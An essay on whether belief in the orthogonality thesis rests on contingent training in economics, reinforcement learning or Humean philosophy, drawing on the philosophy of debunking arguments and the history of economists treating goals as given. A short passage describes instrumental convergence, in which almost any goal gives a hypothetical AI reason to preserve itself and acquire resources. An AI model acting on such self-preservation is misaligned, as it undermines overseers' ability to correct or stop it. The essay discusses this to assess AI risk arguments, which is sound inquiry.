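# Does belief in the orthogonality of intelligence and values rest on contingent assumptions?

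## The orthogonality thesis and the practice of debunking beliefs

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording, and the thesis has since become a common premise in arguments that very capable AI systems could be dangerous. If intelligence brought good goals with it, people would have little reason to worry about the goals of a "superintelligence", a machine far more intelligent than any human.

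Some people expect that a mind that understood everything would also be wise, and probably kind. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often reply that people expect this because they have only ever dealt with human minds, so they picture every mind as a human one. But the defenders also learned to think about agents in a particular setting, perhaps a course in economics or machine learning, or a philosophy seminar on David Hume. Would they still believe the thesis if they had studied something else, and if not, is that a reason to doubt it?

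### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He says an agent of nearly any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", as in a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. His deliberately silly examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that only calculates decimals of pi forever, and one that only maximizes the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximizer became the example most often used to illustrate the thesis.

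The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This leaves out much of what people ordinarily admire in a clever person. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

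He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, an agent might plan impeccably but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. So a critic who holds that true wisdom makes people good has not yet contradicted the thesis, which is about something narrower than wisdom.

The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very dim system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these take up memory. An agent may also have to connect its motivations to its decision-making to count as having them, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog commentary, points out that he dropped the adjective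 in his later text, and argues that the constraints rule out indefinitely large regions of possible goals for indefinitely large ranges of intelligence. That may be right as a count of possible goals, but the listed exceptions concern minds too small for their goals, or goals that lead a mind to damage itself. They do little to rule out the worrying combination of great intelligence with a simple and terrible goal.

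### Possibility and tendency

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The footnote deserves more attention than it usually gets, because people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for two different claims.

According to the possibility version, highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. According to the tendency version, greater intelligence does not make good goals more likely in the agents that people actually build. Even if a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips could exist, we still have no idea how likely one is. The possibility version is consistent with half of all superintelligences turning out like that, or one in a billion.

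Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on an online reference site about AI, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, and both are claims about what is possible. The weak form is that the possible designs include an agent that optimizes for paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist, inefficiency or defect in how it reflects on itself. This is a bolder claim, but it doesn't address which of the possible designs engineers will build.

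Readers often confuse the two versions. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI), complains about this at length and includes two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The post acknowledges that the samples were tiny, the first wording was ambiguous and an early comment probably swayed the second group. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how common the confusion is, though they do suggest that the name contributes to it.

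The post's main point doesn't depend on the polls. Arguments that a pairing of intelligence and goals is possible have almost no bearing on how probable it is. As the post notes, Bostrom also makes a claim about probability when he writes that an AI with a simple goal such as paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. If so, goals are not spread evenly across the agents people are likely to build, and that claim needs its own evidence.

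The orthogonality thesis could also be true and the argument for danger still fail. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the suggestion that moral learning and general learning are so entangled that a superintelligence would very probably, though not necessarily, have decent goals. He notes that this is, strictly speaking, compatible with the thesis, but it would still undermine the argument for danger. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the thesis to contribute only the claim that training a very intelligent system "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular final goals. He lists the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals as a separate premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, made the general point more bluntly in a 2016 reader comment on the economics site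 Econlib, where he agreed that "only probabilities matter".

People trained on abstract models of agents may believe the orthogonality thesis because they find it easy to imagine a brilliant mind with any goal at all. Being able to coherently imagine such a mind is at least some evidence that it is possible, but very poor evidence about what people will end up building.

### The convergent-ends view

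The opposing position is that sufficiently intelligent agents tend towards the same final goals, and usually good ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) presents a recent version of this convergent-ends view that compares morality with mathematics. It does not matter whether a human or an AI proves a theorem. If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about them. The argument assumes that there is objective moral truth and that the AI is a genuine moral agent. It also implies that such an AI would pursue the objective good whether or not its designers wanted it to.

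However, an agent could know what is right without caring about it, so the view needs something to connect the two. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) lists three requirements: moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts; cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false; and moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Häggström sides with Bostrom and is highly sceptical of moral realism, but he accepts that all three requirements might be met. He also concedes that one of his replies to a critic is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine could keep a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critic was questioning.

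This view is easy to confuse with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. As Tarsney explains, you can't fetch the coffee or make paperclips if you're dead, so almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay in existence. Resources and information are also useful for nearly every goal. A paperclip maximizer and a machine devoted to curing malaria would both want electricity, but this would not make their ultimate aims any more similar. Bostrom defends orthogonality about ends and convergence about means in the same paper, and the two are consistent.

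### Debunking, refuting and the genetic fallacy

One way to attack a belief is to show that it is false. Another is to explain how people came to hold it in a way that gives them no reason to think it true. Philosophers call the second approach debunking. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland describes debunking arguments as attempts to undermine a belief's rational standing with a plausible and unflattering account of its causes. He cites Sigmund Freud, who traced belief in God to wishful thinking. Even if Freud was right about the cause of the belief, God could still exist.

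Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives a cleaner example. You are reading a book about events on a distant planet, and you believe it until someone convinces you that it is a work of fiction whose author had no information about any distant planet. You should then stop believing what you read, because you have lost your reason for believing it. The planet might still, by luck, be just as the book describes, and Korman stresses that debunking alone cannot show a belief to be inaccurate. Whether a causal explanation of a belief takes away the reason for holding it depends on further premises about how those causes relate to the facts.

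People who ignore this limit risk the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief only by its origin. A post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), gives the example of someone who objects to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. The objection fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. The post credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, while Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says it was introduced "probably in the 1920s or 1930s".

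Klement thinks the origins of a belief sometimes matter. Suppose a man bases a belief on the answer of a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. On some accounts of justification, his belief is unjustified. But the toy is right about half the time, so the belief's origin gives us no reason to think it is false. We would have such a reason only if the source produced falsehoods much more often than truths, and Klement expects such sources to be rare.

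The same limit applies to both sides. Suppose we discovered that growing up among humans is the only reason you believe clever machines will be kind, or that studying economics is the only reason I believe they could want anything at all. Neither discovery would settle what clever machines will want.

### How Bostrom explains the opposite belief

*The Superintelligent Will* begins with a debunking argument. Before stating the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom has a section on avoiding anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that are not human. He asks the reader to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill would have had nearly identical brains. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because our sense of how much minds can differ comes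 from comparing humans with humans.

Bostrom then turns to motives. People say that a car "didn't want to start", though they have no reason to expect a car to have anything like human drives. His main example, taken from Yudkowsky, is the covers of old pulp science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a monstrous, bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would desire a human woman. He found her attractive and assumed that attractiveness was an inherent property of hers, to which any creature would respond. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could be stranger than the alien. Because the alien evolved, it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these.

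The passage works like Korman's novel, though Bostrom does not use the word "debunking". We expect a machine to want what we want because we model other minds on our own, and we would do this just as readily if machines wanted none of those things. Our expectation is therefore weak evidence of what a machine would want. Bostrom also argues for the thesis directly, on the grounds that a search for effective plans can serve any goal.

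The anthropomorphism explanation fits someone who just assumes that a machine will be curious or benevolent. It fits *Against Coercion* much less well, because *Against Coercion* argues from premises about moral truth and moral agency, while the pulp illustrator made no argument. To debunk that version, one would have to show that anthropomorphism also lies behind the premises. Bostrom doesn't try to show this, and instead answers the moral realist separately, with the point about missing faculties.

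*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still traces misconceptions about AI to anthropomorphism. But it also describes an opposite error, "mechanomorphism", which is to imagine an AI as an ordinary machine gone wrong, like a runaway lawnmower. This addition is notable from two people who think AI is extremely dangerous, since it allows that thinking of AI as an ordinary machine can mislead people as badly as thinking of it as human.

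### Turning the method round

Counter-debunking turns a debunking argument on the people who first made it. If living among humans makes people's hope for kind machines suspect, then being educated in models that separate goals from intelligence might make belief in the orthogonality thesis suspect. That belief has three main possible sources.

- **Economics.** The standard economic agent maximizes a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that can have almost any content, so a person who learned to think about agents this way may find the thesis obvious before hearing any argument for it.
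- **Reinforcement learning.** In this branch of machine learning an engineer supplies a reward function, the rule that assigns the number the system learns to accumulate, and a practitioner who has swapped one such rule for another many times may come to think of goals in general as interchangeable parts.
- **Humean philosophy.** Students of Hume learn that beliefs alone cannot motivate and that action always requires some desire, from which it is a short step to thinking that no amount of knowledge could change what a machine ultimately wants.

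Each suspicion has some support in published work. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writes that the separation of intelligence from values is "assumed a priori in classical decision theory", where it is convenient for mathematical modelling, and he considers it highly unrealistic for living things. Dung offers reinforcement learning as evidence for the thesis, but a suspicious reader could argue that the intuition came from reinforcement learning in the first place. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, calls the thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, although Bostrom denies that it presupposes Hume's account of motivation.

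None of these passages is a counter-debunking argument. Dung and Armstrong defend the thesis. Heylighen comes closest, but he argues that the thesis is wrong about organisms and today's language models, and does not claim that people believe it because they were taught decision theory. That further claim would need evidence about what led people to believe the thesis.

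## What an account of a belief's origin must show to count against it

Every belief has causes, and many causes are also good reasons. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with an everyday case. White believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Similarly, if a survey found that nearly everyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis first came across it in an economics course, that finding would not by itself count against anyone's belief.

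To debunk a belief, one has to find a cause that does not justify it and show that the believer has no other grounds for it.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. X caused the person's belief.
2. X would have caused the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no independent support for the belief, meaning grounds that do not pass through X.
4. Therefore, the person is not justified in holding the belief.

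The philosopher Richard Joyce's 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality* gives a pure example, which Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* discusses at length. In it, you have always believed that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. You then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this, and that another pill makes people believe he won. Joyce thinks the discovery should "place this belief on the dubious list", even though Napoleon did lose. The pill would have given you the same belief if Napoleon had won. The example also assumes that you have no other grounds for the belief. Once you have read a decent history of the battle, you can go back to believing that Napoleon lost.

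An economics course differs from a pill that implants a belief, because it gives students concepts to reason with. Sinclair makes a similar point about evolutionary accounts of morality: explaining why people can make moral judgements at all does not explain why they make the particular ones they do. Joyce answered by imagining a different pill, which makes you form beliefs about Napoleon but leaves random events around you to settle which ones. Those beliefs would be dubious too, but largely because the events that settle them are random. A student who learns what a utility function is, and later uses the concept to argue that a machine could want anything, has done some reasoning, which may be good or bad.

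Philosophers also use the word "debunking" for arguments with other conclusions. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, calls arguments of the type above "Off-Track Arguments" and contrasts them with "Explanatory Arguments", which are arguments that something probably doesn't exist, since we can explain people's belief in it without supposing that it does. He thinks the two conflict when someone uses both against morality, because the complaint that our moral beliefs fail to track the moral truth assumes that there is one, and the Explanatory Argument is meant to undermine that assumption. Debunking belief in the orthogonality thesis is easier in this respect. There is presumably a fact about whether a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, so we can sensibly ask whether a person's training helped their beliefs track it.

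### Street's Darwinian argument

The best-known modern debunking argument is about values in general. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. She begins with the causal claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

Street supports this claim by comparing common judgements with their opposites. People nearly everywhere judge that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. An opposite judgement would be that someone's kindness to you is a reason to harm them. Creatures with such values would have left few descendants, and we don't find these values widely held in any culture. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have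 helped them. If we had evolved like lions, among whom males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral views would presumably be very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the biology being roughly as she supposes.

This leaves the realist with a dilemma about how natural selection relates to the truth about values. If there is no relation, relying on values that evolution gave us is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that our ancestors did better because they could perceive what was really valuable. Street replies that a rival explanation is simpler, clearer and more informative. Judging that you should feed your children makes you feed them, which helps them survive whether or not the judgement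 is true.

The realist can answer that people correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them. Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But when we reflect on one value we have to rely on others, which evolution also shaped, so if all our values are suspect, anything we could use to check them is suspect too.

This last step matters for the orthogonality thesis, because of how its defenders argue. Bostrom's direct argument is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. A suspicious reader could reply that this argument works because he defines intelligence as skill at planning and prediction, and that he took the definition from the same frame that made the thesis seem obvious. In that case the argument is not independent support. (I don't need to have learned the definition from an economist to find it useful, so the reply needs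 evidence too.)

The two cases differ greatly, though, because evolution plausibly influenced every value we have, whereas economics did not teach anyone everything they know about minds. Kelly, in *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*, distinguishes global debunking, which targets all of morality at once, from selective debunking, which he prefers. The selective debunker picks out one psychological mechanism, shows that it is flawed, works out which judgements it influences, and discounts those. Counter-debunking has to be selective too. A person who stops trusting what economics taught her about goals can still use what she knows about animals, brains and computer programs.

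### What "whether or not it was true" means

Many debunking arguments go wrong at the second premise, which is easy to confuse with the much weaker claim that we can explain the belief without mentioning the fact believed. Sinclair shows that this weaker claim is not enough. My belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is justified, even though tomorrow's sunrise played no part in causing it, because it hasn't happened yet.

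He also gives a moral example. Someone judges that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes agony the victim doesn't want. We can explain this judgement by citing the agony and the person's evolved capacity for moral judgement, without mentioning wrongness. But if the act is wrong because it causes agony, the person is responding to what makes it wrong. Without the agony, the act would not have been wrong, and the person would not have judged it wrong.

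To debunk belief in the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that the believer's training would have led to the same belief even if the thesis were false. It would not be enough to object that no superintelligent paperclip maximizer ever caused anyone to believe that one is possible, because facts about what is possible don't usually cause beliefs in that way. Prescott-Couch credits the philosopher Amia Srinivasan with a related observation, that many philosophers are realists about subjects they think have no causal influence on anything.

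If the minds described by the possibility version of the thesis are logically possible, they could not have failed to be possible, so it is hard to say what economists would have believed if the logical facts had been different. We can instead ask how the same habit of thought performs on similar questions. Most people can easily picture a village barber who shaves all the men in the village who don't shave themselves, and no one else. But there can't be such a man, because if he shaves himself then he doesn't, and if he doesn't then he does. A person who accepted every combination that was easy to picture would accept the barber too. If training in economics makes people accept combinations of goals and intelligence merely because the notation allows them, it has the same weakness.

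Even the stronger claim does not always remove justification. Suppose a misprint in the official timetable says that a train leaves at nine. Your belief that it leaves at nine is false, but it is justified until someone tells you about the misprint. Sinclair, citing White, makes the general objection that false beliefs can be justified, so justification cannot require that you would have dropped the belief if it were false. Learning that your source would have given you the same answer either way is what undermines the justification.

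### How much support a frame removes

Suppose you know nothing about a claim and so think it equally likely to be true or false. You then learn that an expert believes it. Suppose also that experts of this sort believe such claims with probability 0.8 when they are true and 0.4 when they are false. Out of 100 such claims, 50 true and 50 false, the expert would believe 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. Learning that she believes the claim therefore moves your odds that it is true from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

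In general, we multiply the odds by the ratio between the two probabilities:

odds after learning of the belief = odds before × P(expert believes it, if true) / P(expert believes it, if false)

Here the ratio is 0.8/0.4, which is 2.

Now suppose the expert belongs to a profession whose frame makes its members believe the claim with probability 0.8 whether or not it is true. She will believe 40 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. The ratio is 1, so your odds stay at 1:1. Her belief is not evidence for the claim, however intelligent and sincere she is.

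Learning about the frame should lower your confidence from 67 per cent to only 50 per cent, because you have lost some support for the claim without gaining evidence against it. If the two original probabilities were reversed, to 0.4 and 0.8, her belief would be evidence against the claim and would move even odds to 1:2. People who say that economists "only" believe the orthogonality thesis because of their training sometimes write as if they had shown something like this. They would need a reason to think that economics makes its students worse than a coin toss on the question, which is a much stronger claim.

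A frame may explain only some of the experts' belief, in which case their belief still gives the claim some support. Suppose half the experts believe the claim because of the frame and the other half are the more discerning sort we began with. An expert picked at random then believes the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so learning that this expert believes it moves even odds to 4:3, or about 57 per cent.

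The result also depends on what else you know. Suppose you already had a separate argument that put the odds at 3:1 in favour, and the expert's agreement raised them to 6:1. Finding out about the frame takes you back to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. This is why the argument needs a separate premise about independent support.

The number of experts who agree and where they got the idea also matter. Two experts who reach the belief separately, each with the original 0.8 chance of holding it if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, would move even odds to 4:1. If the second believes it only because the first taught him, the odds remain at 2:1. A large consensus within one discipline can therefore provide little more evidence than one member's opinion.

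### Philosophers from Oxford and Harvard

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem about his own education in his 2000 book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* His example was the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is ("some bachelors are untidy"). W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, had attacked the distinction. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, while those who studied at Oxford, as he did, mostly accepted it. He could have gone to Harvard instead, and if he had, he would probably have rejected it too.

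Cohen did not think this was a coincidence, and he found it disturbing. In some sense he thought the distinction was sound because he had studied at Oxford, but having studied there is no reason to think so.

Cohen's case is much closer to that of the orthogonality thesis than the pill case is, because his teachers gave him arguments that he found convincing. But students at Harvard heard arguments from equally impressive people and were convinced of the opposite. Suppose the two departments have the same number of students, each persuades 80 per cent of them of the local view, and one view is right and the other wrong. Then exactly half of the students who agree with their teachers are right. A student who knows only that he agrees with his teachers should therefore give his view even odds, even if all his friends share it.

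Cohen also knew the arguments, but his sense of their strength came partly from Oxford. He could look for some independent support by rereading Quine years later, or by asking people who had studied at neither university.

Cohen's example was striking partly because Harvard and Oxford taught opposite answers to the same question, so he could see how differently he might have turned out. The orthogonality thesis lacks such a contrast. Economics students don't usually hear anything about superintelligence. To build a similar case, one would want to compare them with students from a discipline that leads them to expect intelligence and good goals to go together.

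### Whether a contingent origin is enough

Cohen did not have to give up his belief merely because he would not have held it if his background had been different. A principle requiring that would defeat nearly every belief anyone has. A person who accepts the theory of evolution because her school taught it might have rejected it if her parents had chosen another school. Most of what we know about history, medicine and foreign countries came to us through equally accidental routes. The principle would also defeat itself, since most people who believe it learned it in philosophy seminars they might never have attended.

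White is sceptical that origins matter much in themselves. As Prescott-Couch explains the idea, learning why you hold a belief can prompt you to reconsider it without being evidence of anything. For example, realizing that you think classical music is valuable only because everyone around you does could make you notice that you have never really considered the question. But a friend could have had the same effect by asking why you were so sure, and the friend's question is not evidence about music. If the original explanation had been the problem, learning that you had actually picked up the belief somewhere else should restore your confidence, but it wouldn't.

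White suspects that disagreement is what really troubles us in these cases. We usually discover the influence of our surroundings by meeting people from different surroundings who think differently, and their disagreement may well be evidence against our beliefs. This seems to me to explain much of Cohen's case. He would have had reason to worry even if he had known only that half the able philosophers of his generation disagreed with him. But from the information about Oxford he also learns that the many people who agree with him did not reach their views independently, so he can't use their number to outweigh the disagreement from Harvard.

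Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) proposes a more permissive rule, under which you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. She contrasts this with demanding an independent reason to think you are reliable, which nobody could supply for all their beliefs at once. For example, being unable to check my senses without using them is no reason to think they are unreliable. Under Vavova's rule, the schoolgirl can keep her belief in evolution, since the accident of her schooling is no sign that the school taught her badly. Joyce's pill-taker would have to revise the belief if, for example, the person with the pills was handing out both kinds at random.

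In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan defends believers on the different grounds that some people are lucky in their origins. If a person's upbringing really did put her in touch with the truth, it is not obvious why she should lose her knowledge because someone else's upbringing misled them. That may be right about who has knowledge, but it is less help to someone trying to work out whether he was lucky, because the philosophers at Oxford and those at Harvard can both say they were.

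I think Vavova's rule is the most useful of these for this question, and it fits the arithmetic. If an economist is told that she would have thought otherwise had she studied literature, she has very little reason to change her mind, since studying literature might have kept her ignorant. She has a good reason to change it if she learns that people with her training accept claims like this one at the same rate whether they are true or false.

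### Origins that support a belief

An account of a belief's origin can also count in its favour. Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, imagines advising a colleague to seem mild and unambitious if she wants to advance in the company. A bystander tells him that he is only saying this because he fears she will get the positions he wants. The bystander could instead have told her that the advice came from real concern and long experience of the company. Both claims are about what caused the advice, but the second gives her more reason to take it.

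*Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* (2022), by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, discusses a favourable kind of origin story, Bernard Williams's account of why people value truth for its own sake. People living together need information about dangers and opportunities that they can't all see for themselves. If everyone told the truth only when it suited them, nobody could rely on what they heard. A group therefore does better if its members care about truthfulness even when it brings them no advantage. This explanation begins with self-interest, but people who learn it have no reason to stop valuing truth and, if anything, understand better why it is worth valuing.

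Queloz thinks humble origins embarrass us only if we assumed that fine things must have fine origins. He mentions James Watson, who admitted that a desire for fame helped drive his search for the structure of DNA. Watson wanted to be famous for finding the right answer, which gave him a reason to look for it.

Suppose economists came to treat people's goals as given because it made the mathematics manageable. That convenience would not by itself count against the assumption. *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (Queloz 2021) suggests looking for the practical need an idea serves. A model that leaves goals open might have lasted because it helped people reason about buyers and sellers with very different aims, which would count in its favour.

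That would only be a reason to use the model, though. Queloz says that his method examines what ideas do for us, not whether the judgements we make with them are true. A utility function may be excellent for studying wheat prices and still be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could want. To support the orthogonality thesis itself, the origin story would have to show that the people who developed the model were responding to something about minds, for example that they kept meeting capable agents with wildly different final goals.

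### The argument applied to orthogonality

With the blanks filled in, the counter-debunking argument runs as follows:

1. A frame from economics, reinforcement learning or Humean philosophy caused the person to believe the orthogonality thesis.
2. The frame would have led the person to believe the thesis about as readily if it were false.
3. The person has no support for the thesis that does not pass through the frame.
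4. Therefore, the person is not justified in believing the thesis.

This is a reconstruction from the general literature on debunking. As with Street's argument, the premise about causes needs its own evidence. Smyth warns that people who explain beliefs by hidden motives seldom collect any, and rely on the story seeming obvious to those who already agree with them. It is easy to say "You only think that because you're an economist" without evidence. Historical documents can show what textbooks and early papers on AI assumed about goals, but not what their readers concluded. Personal testimony is more direct evidence of that, though people often misremember how they came to believe something. A survey could find that economists accept the thesis more often than other people do, but people who already think about goals in a detached way may be more likely to study economics. An experiment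 that randomly exposed people to a frame would avoid that problem.

Formal analysis mainly helps determine whether the framework would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. If expected-utility theory or the mathematics of reward gives some reason to think that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, then people who learned the thesis from it had some evidence for the thesis. If the theory just lets the user specify any goal, it would be the same in a world where every sufficiently intelligent mind ended up kind. The history of the disciplines also matters, because it may show whether anyone adopted the assumption after studying actual agents or only because it was convenient.

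Philosophical arguments, direct arguments for the thesis and observations of trained AI systems are all relevant to whether the belief has support independent of its origin. One clear example of a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre final goal would support the possibility version, but to assess the tendency version, one would want to know how goals vary with ability across many systems. Philosophical arguments must also be checked for reliance on the assumptions being questioned. If someone's reliance on Hume's account of motivation is in question, an argument that depends on that account can't give their belief independent support.

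The conclusion can also differ from person to person. An economist who finds the thesis natural because of her lecture notes, and has never thought about it further, might lose her justification for believing it, while a colleague who took the same course and has since worked through the direct arguments keeps his.

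## Historical documents: how economics and AI came to treat goals as given

Economists have written things that resemble the orthogonality thesis, which would help explain how an economics course could make the thesis feel obvious. From about 1910 onwards, leading economists declined to ask where people's goals come from or whether those goals are good, and the best-known AI textbook later took a similar approach to defining a rational machine. But these authors set goals aside for different reasons, and most of them made no claim about what a very intelligent mind could want.

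### Selfish agents and utility maximizers

Critics of economics often attack *homo economicus*, or "economic man", a name people use for two models that are easy to confuse. One is a selfish person, who wants money and comfort for himself. The other is a utility maximizer, who ranks outcomes consistently and chooses the highest-ranked one available, whatever the outcomes are. A nun who raises money for a hospital and wastes none of it could be a perfect utility maximizer without being selfish.

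Only the idea of a utility maximizer resembles the orthogonality thesis. A selfish person has particular goals, and someone who thought that all intelligent agents were selfish would reject the thesis's claim that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. So even if studying economics makes people expect selfishness, that would not explain why anyone believes the thesis.

Economists took a while to treat people's goals as given. According to Martin's *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules* (2026), John Stuart Mill in the 1840s treated economics as the study of social life as if it arose purely from self-interest, plus a little impatience and laziness. Philip Wicksteed objected to this in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910). In a passage that appears in Liberty Fund's *Wicksteed on the Psychology of Choice*, he writes that economic relations help us to accomplish "our purposes,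 whatever they may be", which means the purposes come from elsewhere. He thought this let economists drop the simplified psychology of economic man and take people as they are.

Wicksteed replaced egoism with "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". In a trade, I may be thinking of anyone except the person I am trading with. Martin's example is a shopper buying canned food for a food bank. She looks for the lowest price and ignores the shops' interests, although her purpose is charitable. Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations (1910)* quotes him as seeing no "taint or presumption of selfishness" in this kind of dealing.

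Wicksteed's economics did not require him to think that reason cannot judge purposes. An economist can ignore people's purposes when explaining the price of bread and still think some of them are foolish. Wicksteed was also a scholar of Aristotle. Lutz (1994) explains in *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions* that, for Aristotle, a fully rational person had to choose ends wisely as well as be good at reaching them.

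### Robbins and neutrality between ends

The London economist Lionel Robbins built this attitude into his definition of economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he described the subject as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". It followed, he wrote, that economics is "entirely neutral between ends".

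Historians disagree about where Robbins got his definition of economics. According to Bostaph, in *The Enduring Significance of Robbins*, Henry William Spiegel traced it to Wicksteed. But Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, points out that Robbins's footnote to it cites Carl Menger, Ludwig von Mises and three other writers, not Wicksteed.

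Robbins illustrated neutrality with a community of pleasure-seekers who spend their days on orgies and sleep. A preacher like Savonarola, the friar who denounced luxury in Renaissance Florence, arrives and converts them all to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can describe the community before and after with the same theory, since only demand has changed.

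This example shows that economics can be neutral about goals without implying that intelligence has no influence on them. Robbins does not say whether the preacher had good arguments, or whether the most intelligent pleasure-seekers converted first. Even if everyone who thought hard enough about life became an ascetic, Robbins's economics would work just as well, and economists would record a fall in those people's demand for wine.

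Elsewhere Robbins went beyond neutrality. He thought there was a "logical gulf" between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be, and that no science could settle a disagreement about ultimate preferences. He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether it is ethical to charge interest, but all except perhaps Lenin might well agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates.

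The committee is closer to the orthogonality thesis, because it suggests that able and well-informed people can keep disagreeing about ends. But Robbins also thought that knowledge influences what people pursue. He argued that most political difficulties arise because people want things they cannot have together, such as cheap goods as consumers and protection as producers, and that economics lets them choose ends they can achieve together. He held that science cannot prove an ultimate preference correct, but this doesn't imply that a mind's ultimate preferences stay the same however much it understands.

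Robbins wanted economists to think hard about ethics, just as a botanist may have opinions about the layout of gardens. Colander argues in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins thought value judgements belonged in applied policy work, and that economists have since lost this part of his message. They kept the value-free conception of economics, which Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, describes as widely though not universally accepted today. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) finds Robbins's basic principles in most economics textbooks, but argues that they are less neutral than they look. Many students have therefore learned to treat goals as coming from outside the theory, though probably far fewer have learned Robbins's reasons for treating them that way.

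### Stigler and Becker on tastes

The Chicago economist Gary Becker also adopted Robbins's definition, according to a Cato Institute review of the *Essay*. In 1977 Becker and his colleague George Stigler published *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". The title alone could be read as an economist's version of the orthogonality thesis, in which any agent can want anything.

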